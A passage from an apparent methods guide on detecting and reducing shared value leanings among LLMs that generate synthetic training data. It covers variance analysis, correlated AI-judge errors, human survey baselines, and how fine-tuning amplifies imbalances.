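Adding a second judge improves the average more than doubling the generators or even using ten times as many prompts, and it costs less because it reuses the existing drafts. This result depends on the assumed figures. If a pilot found that judges barely differed, the money would be better spent elsewhere. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, for example, differences between questions were the largest source of variance, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key, so it has no judge.

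The third column uses a shorter formula. With full crossing, the general effects of prompts and judges cancel, which leaves

Var(difference) = 2 × [σ_GP²/P + σ_GJ²/J + σ_e²/(PJ)]

The number of generators does not appear in the formula, so adding generators would not sharpen the comparison between two particular ones. Adding them would, however, make the estimate of ρ more precise. With 500 responses per generator and the same estimate of 0.015, going from eight generators to 20 would narrow the interval for ρ from 0.006–0.066 to about 0.008–0.034. Keeping eight generators and giving each 5,000 prompts would only narrow it to 0.007–0.061.

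If the list of judges is fixed, a study can rotate several judges with no more scoring than a single judge would need. Zhu and colleagues assign the judges to responses in turn, so that each scores an equal number and their constant shifts cancel in the average. In their tests with five judges, rotation reduced the variance by 30 to 35 per cent compared with picking a judge at random for each response. In a test for generator effects, each judge should score all the generators' drafts for any prompt it is given. Otherwise, a lenient judge could raise the average of whichever generator it assessed more often.

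The projection counts differences between judges as uncertainty even if the developer will only ever use those judges, which Messing found makes the intervals wider than necessary. The pilot should use the models planned for the real test, because in Messing's simulations, variance estimates for one type of model were off by 55 to 154 per cent when the components came from another. Using those components still identified the most useful change to the design in about nine cases out of ten.

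## Finding leanings that all the generators share

The eight generators in the worked example favoured freedom in 61 per cent of their responses on average, with a ρ of only 0.015. If people in the target population would favour freedom in 45 per cent of the same cases, the average is 16 points too high, and even the most family-centred generator, at 52 per cent, is above the target. Comparing the generators with one another cannot reveal this shared shift, because it cancels out.

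A shared leaning can also cause more error than the differences between generators. For a generator picked at random, the expected squared error is B² + σ_b², where B is the shift common to all generators and σ_b² is the variance between them. Here the two terms are 0.0256 and 0.0036, so the shared leaning accounts for 88 per cent of the total. Using 40 generators with 100 responses each would shrink the margin of error from 5.4 points to about 2.5, but the interval would still be centred on 61 per cent.

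Survey researchers face the same limit with interviewer bias. When no record of the truth exists, they can at least compare the answers with those from a survey without interviewers to see whether interviewers shift them. In one study that Ackermann-Piek and colleagues cite, respondents were more likely to say that the US government should give more help to African Americans if an interviewer administered the survey than if none did. For synthetic data, the equivalent comparison uses answers that people write to the same prompts without a model.

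### How alike the models' values are

Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts. The people chose between ready-made responses that expressed different values, and their average scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in every direction. In English, all 21 models wrote almost exclusively secular and self-expressive responses. Only 41 per cent of people's scores were at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The comparison is inexact because the people chose responses while the models wrote them.

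In a much larger comparison using questionnaires, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The squared distance combines the difference in averages and the difference in spread, and the difference in averages accounted for about 92 per cent of it. The models therefore differed from people mainly by the kind of shift that B describes.

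*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* found a shared leaning on only one dimension of the World Values Survey map. All ten models that the researchers could place on the map, including four from Chinese developers, fell in the self-expression half, but six were on the secular side and four on the traditional side. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries, so the direction of the shared leaning is better established than its size.

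*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the daughter's dilemma. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into questions with four possible actions, each expressing a different value. They then counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. These counts correlated at 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair of models, while the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference is due to chance, because each person answered only about 107 questions and most models answered tens of thousands.

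The models' average also correlated at 0.99 with the people's average, so models can resemble each other without having unusual priorities. But a correlation does not measure how strong the preferences are. If people chose one value in 12 per cent of cases and another in 8, while models chose them in 15 and 5, the two patterns could correlate perfectly even though the models' preference was much stronger. A developer who needs the right percentages has to compare them directly.

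Some studies find more variety. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), models from the same developer agreed on 76.8 per cent of value questions, and models from different developers agreed on 72.2 per cent. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports moderate similarity in the values expressed by models from one provider, but almost none between Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models probably have less room to differ when they choose from four ready-made actions than when they write a response.

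Claims that models give similar answers also need a human baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises an influential study for comparing models' answers to one prompt with their answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same prompt will be more alike than answers to unrelated prompts, even when people write them.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) provides such a baseline, though for judgements of importance rather than cultural values. It compares the sentences that 18 models ranked as most important in 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document, where each reader or model picked 14 of 70 sentences, two readers shared about 4, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, an unusually similar pair, shared almost 9. After allowing for sentence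 position and length, the median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. Pairs of models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024, so a developer cannot assume that newer generators will be more varied.

### Why a panel of AI judges may miss the leaning

Adding AI judges or coders from other companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

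Recent judges show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. A panel's effective sample size is the number of independent judges it is equivalent to, and it falls as the average correlation between the judges' errors (r) rises. On a general benchmark, r was 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. They were right over 90 per cent of the time, which left few errors to share. On pairs about safety, a subject closer to values, their accuracy fell to 71 per cent and r was 0.60.

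Adding judges to a panel helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. The panel provided as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

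*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used similar tasks but measured how well a panel reproduces the whole distribution of human answers, including their disagreements. The panel's squared error consists of a constant offset from people and an error that varies between items. Averaging the judges' answers removes only the part of the varying error that the judges do not share. Across three tasks, 32 judges came as close to the human distribution as two to four randomly chosen people would have. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised the figure only slightly, to between 2.4 and 4.0. Asking five people about each prompt could therefore give a better estimate of what people would say than adding dozens of models.

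None of these tasks concerns family or autonomy, so the numbers may not apply to value coding. But they show that agreement between companies' models is weak evidence that the models are right. Judges also make more similar errors when they share prompts or evaluation criteria, according to *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for AI annotation.

### Why models resemble each other

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text, so the models can acquire the same associations before any preference training. Developers then reward similar qualities, such as helpfulness and caution, often with similar alignment methods. They also train models on other models' outputs (*distillation*), which could spread a leaning between companies, just as opinions passed from teacher models to student models through maths solutions. *Three Ceilings* (2026), citing an earlier audit,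 names all three causes.

Researchers have not established how much each cause contributes. If the training text were decisive, models trained on different languages should differ more. The three Qwen models in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, though trained heavily on Chinese text, were all on the self-expression side. But that study's questions were all in English, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a weaker lean in other languages, which suggests that the language of the prompt matters.

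Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of post-training by fine-tuning three small models with reinforcement learning. The correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This training alone did not make the small models as similar to one another as the leading models are, though leading companies train their models far more extensively.

Ability may matter too. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out that faulty test questions could also cause some of the agreement on wrong answers. Whatever the causes, choosing generators from several companies or countries does not guarantee that their leanings will cancel.

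### Choosing a human standard

A developer can compare the generators with an existing survey, with people's recorded choices between chatbot responses (as in the public datasets PRISM and Community Alignment), or with a new sample of people.

| Standard | Coverage | Age | Language | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | About 95,000 people in many countries | 2017–2022 | Local languages | Answered general questions |
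| PRISM | 1,500 people, with balanced samples only for the US and UK | 2024 | 99% English | Judged chatbot responses |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | 2025 | 66% not English | Judged chatbot responses |
| New human sample | Any population the developer can recruit | Current | Needs translation | Answered the test's own prompts |

The World Values Survey covers the most populations, but its latest wave dates from 2017–2022, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) still had to use it. A model cannot reliably update the figures, since *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) found that models represent differences between countries better than changes over time. For Europe, a developer could use the latest round of the European Social Survey, which covers 28 countries and was published in 2025.

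The survey's larger weakness is that general attitudes don't translate directly into advice. Someone may agree that adult children have a duty to care for their parents and still tell this particular daughter to take the job. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 between the values people endorsed in a questionnaire and those they chose in scenarios, and 0.32 for the models. If a generator's advice differs from a survey percentage, the cause could be the generator or the change of task.

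PRISM and Community Alignment contain judgements of text, which are closer to preference data, but people could choose only among model-written responses, and these may have included no traditional option. The responses in PRISM came from 21 models but differed so little in their values that when Zhang, Milli and colleagues relabelled them to favour one value at a time and trained models on the result, the models hardly moved towards that value. For Community Alignment, the researchers prompted a model to write responses that represented diverse values. This dataset also has choices from at least ten people for each of 2,582 prompts, so it shows how much people disagree about the same case, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt.

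A new sample avoids most of these mismatches and doesn't have to be expensive. Huang and colleagues spent $1,303 to collect about 5,000 usable answers from Americans to scenarios. Costs will be higher in some countries, and each population needs its own translation. Professional translators prepared the prompts and responses for the five-country study. A developer should also have local speakers check that terms such as "hiring a carer" describe a realistic option. Existing data are still useful for deciding which topics and populations to test first.

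### The check against people

The check uses a subset of the test's prompts:

1. Define the target population and the question before looking at any results. "What would you advise her to do?" measures people's own advice, whereas "Which response do you prefer?" also measures their taste in writing.
2. Draw prompts at random from every stratum and translate them. Have every generator answer the same prompts in the same language.
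3. Recruit people from each population and give them randomly chosen prompts to answer in writing, without an interviewer or a chatbot.
4. Score both sets of answers by the same rule, with the coder unaware of which answers are human. Estimate the coder's error rates separately for human and generated text, because the two may differ in style.
5. For each prompt, subtract the share of people who favour freedom from the generators' average share. Average these differences separately for each population, with weights if the sample has too many young or educated people.

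Suppose five South Koreans answer each of 200 prompts, giving 1,000 human answers, and all eight generators answer the same prompts. The average difference D is 0.61 − 0.45 = 0.16. Its variance is approximately

Var(D) = s²/P + (q − 1)ρ_h v/n + σ_b²/G

The first term covers the choice of prompts and the chance variation in the answers to them. Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between prompts, say 0.25, and P is the number of prompts, 200. The second term is needed if each person answers several prompts, because a traditional person may give traditional advice every time. With q = 10 prompts per person, 100 people supply the n = 1,000 answers. The assumed values are 0.1 for the correlation ρ_h between one person's answers and 0.1 for the variance v among different people's answers to the same prompt. The last term applies only if the G = 8 generators are meant to represent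 generators in general.

| Uncertainty included | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with one answer per person | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| The same, with ten answers per person | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Also the choice of generators | 2.9 | 6.0 |

Even with the widest margin, the shared leaning is between 10 and 22 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the interval had included zero, the developer could have ruled out only leanings outside it. A check of 20 prompts would have a margin of over 10 points and could easily miss a serious leaning.

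Pooling populations can hide the error. In the earlier example, averaged across the two generators, 52.5 per cent of the South Korean responses and 70.5 per cent of the Swedish ones favoured freedom. If the true shares were 40 and 80 per cent, the errors would be +12.5 and −9.5 points. These average 1.5 points, although the generators make the two countries look far more similar than they are.

For data that simulate a population, the developer should also check whether the personas disagree with each other as much as real people do. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey. The persona descriptions explained about 70 per cent of the variance in each of two models' answers, but only 19 per cent in the real people's answers. A dataset like this could match a country's average while leaving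 out many of the people whose answers differ from what their background suggests.

The human answers are also an imperfect standard. When Huang and colleagues repeated some scenarios within a session, people gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time. Averaging over many people removes most of this random inconsistency, but it would not remove the effect of a shared wish to appear dutiful. Anonymity reduces that risk but does not eliminate it.

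### When matching a population is not the aim

A developer may not want a model to give the advice that most people would give. In some populations the majority may hold discriminatory views, and a constitution may call for fairness or independence whatever the majority thinks. Models could also agree because their developers deliberately trained them towards the same widely accepted values. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluations should describe the distributions of values a system expresses, without prescribing what those values ought to be. On that view, the 16-point difference describes how the data differ from South Koreans' answers but doesn't by itself show that the data are flawed.

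This objection is correct, but it makes a clear specification more important, because a gap is an error only relative to a standard. A simulated population or a named group of human raters provides a standard, but for a constitution the developer has to write one. For example, the developer could require that advice not favour either side in more than 60 per cent of cases where both choices are reasonable. The generators' 61 per cent would narrowly fail that test, regardless of what South Koreans think.

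If the specification doesn't cover this, neither 45 nor 61 per cent is wrong, but the developer would be adopting the models' shared leaning without choosing it. The developer can at least compare the data with several populations to see whose advice the data resemble.

A percentage alone may also be too vague. Generators could meet a target of 45 per cent by taking the daughter's side in 45 of 100 responses and the father's in the other 55, or by writing 100 responses that each lean slightly towards the father. Simulating a divided population requires the first dataset, while training a chatbot to help each user weigh both sides requires something closer to the second.

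## Reducing a generator effect once it is found

The eight generators in the worked example typically differ from their average by six points. Together, they also favour freedom 16 points more often than people in the target population do. Fixing one of these errors can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. If refusals or a quality filter cause the gap, the developer should fix those first. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with the instructions, which are easy to change, and to replace generators or alter the data only if a gap remains.

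| Remedy | Differences between generators | Shared leaning | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter specification | Reduces them | Reduces it only if the text sets a standard | Every draft becomes equally bland |
| More generators | Averages them out | No effect | The data look more neutral than they are |
| A generator for each culture | Hides them | May shrink, grow or reverse it | A new bias replaces the old one |
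| Removing an outlier | Reduces them | May increase it | The outlier may be closest to the target |
| Correction with human data | Reduces them if applied to each generator | Corrects the average | The individual responses stay as they were |

### Tightening the specification

*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion in ranking responses when principles conflict or give too little guidance. Disagreement between models shows where these problems are. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* tested five OpenAI models against the company's published specification. Frequent violations by all five were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. Some of these scenarios exposed direct conflicts between principles. In others, every response passed the compliance check even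 though the models handled the request very differently. Conflicts need a rule about which principle takes priority, while the other cases need definitions, examples or a ruling on the edge case.

The instruction to write "helpful, honest and considerate" advice doesn't specify how to weigh a career against a father's care. A developer could add "Treat both as equally important unless she says which matters more to her." As with standardised interviewing, the weakness is that all the generators may misread the sentence in the same way. If the rule cut the typical difference between generators from six points to three, ρ would fall to about 0.004 and the effective sample size of the 4,000 responses would rise from 464 to about 1,380, but the average could still be 61 per cent. The developer should also read some of the new drafts, because the difference may have narrowed only because every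 generator now avoids giving advice.

It is best to write the rule from one half of the prompts and test it on the other half. Generators disagree on some prompts partly by chance, and their disagreement on those prompts would shrink in a second run even if the specification stayed the same.

### Using more generators

Using four generators instead of one to produce the data halves the typical error from their individual shifts, from 6 points to 3, but leaves the leaning they share at 16 points.

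The generators also have to be mixed within each topic. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied preference data in which one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one. Take any feature of a response, such as bullet points, and let p_c and p_r be the shares of preferred and rejected responses that have it. Someone who saw only this feature could pick out the preferred response with an accuracy of

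½ + ½|p_c − p_r|

The same can happen with a value instead of bullet points. If generator 8 wrote all the preferred responses and generator 1 all the rejected ones, 72 per cent of the preferred responses and 52 per cent of the rejected ones would favour freedom, and the accuracy would be 60 per cent. Adding prompts would not bring the accuracy closer to 50 per cent, because the new pairs would have the same difference between preferred and rejected responses.

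Drawing the generators from a pool replaces the fixed gap with an average one, which can be zero. But if generator 8 supplies the preferred responses on careers and generator 1 supplies them on health, the gaps may cancel overall while the student learns a different leaning on each topic. Pooling also fails if the models that write better responses tend to share a value, since a judge who looks only at quality will keep choosing responses that favour it. The formula gives 50 per cent when preferred and rejected responses both favour freedom 61 per cent of the time, so it cannot be used to detect a leaning that all the generators share.

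Published tests of generator pools measure performance on tasks such as maths and following instructions, not values. Curci and colleagues trained a small OLMo model on data from many generators and an AI judge, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. With data from single pairs of models and no judge, the score fell by 0.1 points on average. The two setups differed in both the number of generators and the use of a judge, but adding generators without a judge also recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested.

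Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) varied the size and make-up of the pool of generating models in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Their method predicts the quality of responses from up to 30 open models, then pairs a response that is probably good with one that is probably bad. They trained the same model on data from four pools.

| Pool | Average gain in benchmark score |
|---|---|
| All 30 models | 0.112 |
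| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |

Repeating the selection of pairs from the full pool with five random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 0.006 in the average gain, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. Ten varied models did far better than the 15 largest. However, these models vary in size, and therefore in quality, which matters because the method needs bad responses as well as good ones and large models write few bad ones. Models of different sizes could still share a cultural leaning, such as favouring leaving the father.

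In the same study, a single pair of models, a large and a small Qwen with no judge, produced the biggest gain of any method under direct preference optimisation (0.137) but the worst reward model. How much variety a dataset needs seems to depend on what the developer trains with it.

Varying the judges can help too. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) analyses models that retrain repeatedly on selected synthetic data. If the selection always follows one preference, a model may lose everything outside that preference. If it follows several, the theory predicts a stable compromise that weights each preference by its share of the selection. A developer who mixes judges with different leanings therefore still has to choose how much of the data each judge selects.

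### Choosing a generator for each culture

A developer might ask a Korean company's model to write the Korean data and a European company's model to write the Swedish data. Survey agencies make a similar choice when they match interviewers to respondents, but matching does not show that the answers are correct.

In the earlier example with two generators, 45 per cent of generator 1's Korean responses and 60 per cent of generator 2's favoured freedom, while the true share was 40. For Sweden the figures were 70 and 71 per cent, against a true share of 80. The best assignment gives Korea to generator 1 and Sweden to generator 2, with errors of +5 and −9 points. But if generator 2 were the Korean company's model, matching models to countries by origin would produce an error of +20 points in Korea. A matched model could also overshoot and portray Koreans as more dutiful than they are. The developer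 should choose by measured error and confirm the choice on new prompts. Both generators should also keep answering a few hundred prompts for both countries, so that the developer can tell differences between the cultures from differences between the models.

Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, found that the best generator can vary by language. They had ten models write training data in six languages, then scored each model on the quality of its data and the performance of the student models trained on it. Neither a model's size nor its benchmark results significantly predicted its score. Gemma 3 27B ranked first on average, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B ranked ninth. GPT-4o mini had the highest score in German but the third-lowest in Arabic.

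The student tests covered chat, maths and cultural knowledge, but cultural knowledge doesn't reveal a model's values, since a model can know Korean customs well and still advise people to ignore them. The researchers also suggest matching the generator's family to the student's when the generator's quality is unknown. This advice is riskier for values, because a student has leanings from its own pretraining, and a generator from the same family may reinforce them.

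A developer can adapt the prompts instead of changing the generator. Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, translated English prompts into 12 languages and had Gemma 3 27B make them more natural and fit them to the local culture. In their illustration, a question about Thanksgiving food becomes one about Christmas in Germany. On a set of hard prompts, an AI judge preferred the student model trained with the adapted prompts to one trained with plain translations in 66 per cent of comparisons. But Gemma also wrote the responses, so its idea of German culture shaped both the prompts and the responses. If it adapted the daughter's letter for Korea by adding that her relatives expect her to stay, that detail would change the advice it then wrote. Local speakers should check such additions.

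### Removing or down-weighting an outlier

Generator 8, at 72 per cent, is the furthest from the average of the eight, and removing it lowers that average from 61 to 59.4 per cent. Generator 1, at 52 per cent, is almost as far from it, and removing generator 1 instead raises the average to 62.3 per cent. Yet generator 1 is the closest of the eight to the 45 per cent found among people. Dropping whichever model disagrees with the rest makes sense only if the majority is right, and here it could discard the best generator.

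Down-weighting has the same problem, and it cannot lower the average to 45 per cent, because any mixture of these generators must lie between 52 and 72 per cent. Unequal weights also reduce precision. If w is each generator's share of the data, the dataset is about as precise as one with 1/Σw² equally weighted generators. Giving half the data to generator 1 and dividing the rest equally among the others lowers the average to 57.1 per cent, but leaves the equivalent of only 3.5 generators.

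Removing a generator is easier to justify when evidence from outside the group supports it, such as a comparison with people, a clear breach of the specification, or a technical fault. Before removing a generator, the developer should measure it again on new prompts, since the most extreme of eight results is usually partly due to luck.

### Correcting the data with human answers

Once an analyst has used the human comparison to estimate the shared leaning at 16 points, they can subtract it from the dataset's average. That gives a better estimate of what people would say, but it doesn't change the responses a student model learns from.

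The developer can resample the responses the student is trained on. Of the 4,000 responses, 2,440 favour freedom and 1,560 favour duty. Keeping all the duty responses and a random 1,276 of the freedom responses brings the share favouring freedom to 45 per cent. Weighting each freedom response by 0.74 and each duty response by 1.41 gives the same share without discarding any responses.

The correction should take place within each topic, and ideally within each prompt, using several drafts. If most of the duty responses answer letters about dying fathers, resampling the whole dataset would mainly add more of those letters, and the student could still learn to recommend leaving in ordinary cases. Applying the correction to each generator separately also removes the differences between their averages.

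Even then, the correction fixes only the percentages. A generator that favours freedom may write weaker arguments for duty, and the correction would keep more of those drafts. It also carries over any error the coder made in sorting the responses.

Human-written responses avoid the weak drafts, but it takes many to move an average. If people favour freedom in 45 per cent of their responses, they would have to write 69 per cent of the dataset to bring its average down from 61 to 50 per cent. A few hundred human responses are more useful for measuring the error than for diluting it.

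### What training does to a remaining imbalance

A student model can exaggerate the imbalance in its training data. Liu and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on 11 mixtures of two groups' opinions, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. On reworded versions of the training questions, supervised fine-tuning exaggerated the imbalance by an average of 13 to 17 points, depending on the model and the groups. Adding direct preference optimisation gave similar figures, 14 to 18 points. The exaggeration persisted when the researchers added five times as many general-knowledge examples, so adding neutral material to a biased dataset is not a reliable remedy.

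Part of the effect comes from the scoring method. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, a researcher who records only the likelier answer will record the first one every time. Using the full probabilities reduced the exaggeration but did not eliminate it. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training data, the models generally leaned the same way as the mixture, but usually by less.

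A more serious reason for doubt is that reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the direction of the leaning, which suggests that the models had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers. The 13 to 17 points may therefore not apply to written advice, but they are still a reason not to assume that a 60 to 40 split will stay at 60 to 40.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove political leanings by further training 11 versions of Llama, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on data with 40 to 60 per cent Democratic answers restored an even split in every case. Direct preference optimisation on balanced data changed the models little. With that method, strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers.

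The mathematics of direct preference optimisation helps to explain this. Let p be the share of pairs in which answer 1 beats answer 2, and let the odds be the student's probability of giving answer 1 divided by its probability of giving answer 2. The training loss is lowest when

odds after = odds before × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the student stays to its starting point. With balanced pairs, p is 0.5, the bracket equals 1 and the odds do not change. The student does best by keeping whatever leaning it had. In supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples, it does best by giving each answer half the time.

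Some models could not reach an even split with any mixture once their training also included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of a model's own answers. When GRPO followed direct preference optimisation, this happened to 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the 11 Qwen versions and 8 of the 11 OLMo versions.

Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues also suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the stage to fix, because it mostly set the models' stances, which resembled those in the training data. Of the relevant examples the researchers sampled from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, 72 per cent were neutral, and models trained on WildChat became more neutral. Of those from the synthetic Alpaca dataset, 67 per cent expressed support for the topic in question, and models trained on Alpaca became more supportive.

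When they built preference pairs with opposite stances, the result depended on the algorithm. Direct preference optimisation strengthened a stance the model already held, but only partly reversed the model's stance when the pairs favoured the opposite one. Proximal policy optimisation, which uses a reward model and penalises departures from the starting model, had almost no effect. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose pairs also contrasted opposing opinions. Ordinary preference pairs differ less, so they are even less likely to correct a leaning.

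A developer should therefore balance the supervised data first, and do so closely, because supervised training can exaggerate any remaining imbalance. The data are balanced when they match the specification, which may call for 45 per cent rather than 50. The correction may also be fragile. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on opposing answers, 20 per cent of the answers flipped if the later stages of training had kept the model's original leaning, compared with 55 per cent if they had changed it.

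### Comparing the students

Balanced data can still produce students with different leanings, for instance if one generator argues for its favoured side more persuasively. The final test therefore compares several students per generator, each trained on a newly generated dataset with its own random seed. Everything else, including the prompts and the base model, stays the same.

Models trained on the same generator's data can differ considerably by chance. Liu and colleagues measured agreement scores over three seeds, and the typical standard deviation ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and training method. Those runs reused the same training examples, so new datasets would probably add to this variation. The closest published design is from Miranda and colleagues, who generated the data three times for every combination of generator and language.

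The table gives the smallest significant difference between two generators chosen in advance from the four tested. The middle column assumes a standard deviation of 4 points between students of the same generator, and the outer columns use the lowest and highest values from Liu and colleagues.

| Students per generator | SD of 1.2 points | SD of 4 points | SD of 7.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
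| 3 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 |

A true difference of exactly this size would reach significance only about half the time, so the developer should plan for a threshold smaller than the gap that matters.

Suppose the developer trains five students for each of four generators, and the standard deviation among students from the same generator is 4 points. Before any remedy, the four groups advise leaving in an average of 50, 54, 57 and 63 per cent of cases. The mean square is 150 between generators and 16 within them, so F is 9.4, well above the 3.2 needed for significance. After the developer tightens the specification, new students average 54, 55, 57 and 58 per cent, and F falls to 1.04, which means the generators now differ only about as much as variation between seeds would produce.

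With only four generators, though, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation between generators in general still extends to almost 7 points. The overall average has stayed at 56 per cent, so if the target is 45, the remedy has reduced the differences between students without bringing their average closer to the target.

The students should write advice on new prompts, since a multiple-choice test may detect only a tendency to pick certain option numbers. A coder unrelated to any of the generators can score the advice. The developer should also test the base model before training, to see how much of the average was already present.

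### What to document

Later users of the dataset can repeat these checks only if its documentation records how the developer made the dataset. A short table is enough. The entries here come from the worked example, with invented details where the example has none.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Generators | Eight models, with developer, dated version, settings and number of responses for each |
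| Judges and coders | The same details, and any relationship to a generator |
| Specification | Full text, with changes made after the first test |
| Assignment | 4,000 prompts shuffled within topics, 500 per generator, one response each |
| Generator effect | ρ = 0.015 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.066) for freedom against duty, before any correction |
| Refusals and filters | Refusals and filtered responses for each generator and topic, with no replacements |
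| Human comparison | 1,000 answers from South Korean adults to 200 of the prompts: 45% favour freedom, against 61% of generated responses (difference 16 points, 95% interval 10 to 22) |
| Corrections | Resampled within topics to 45%, leaving 2,836 responses |
| Student test | Four generators, five students each, F = 1.04 |
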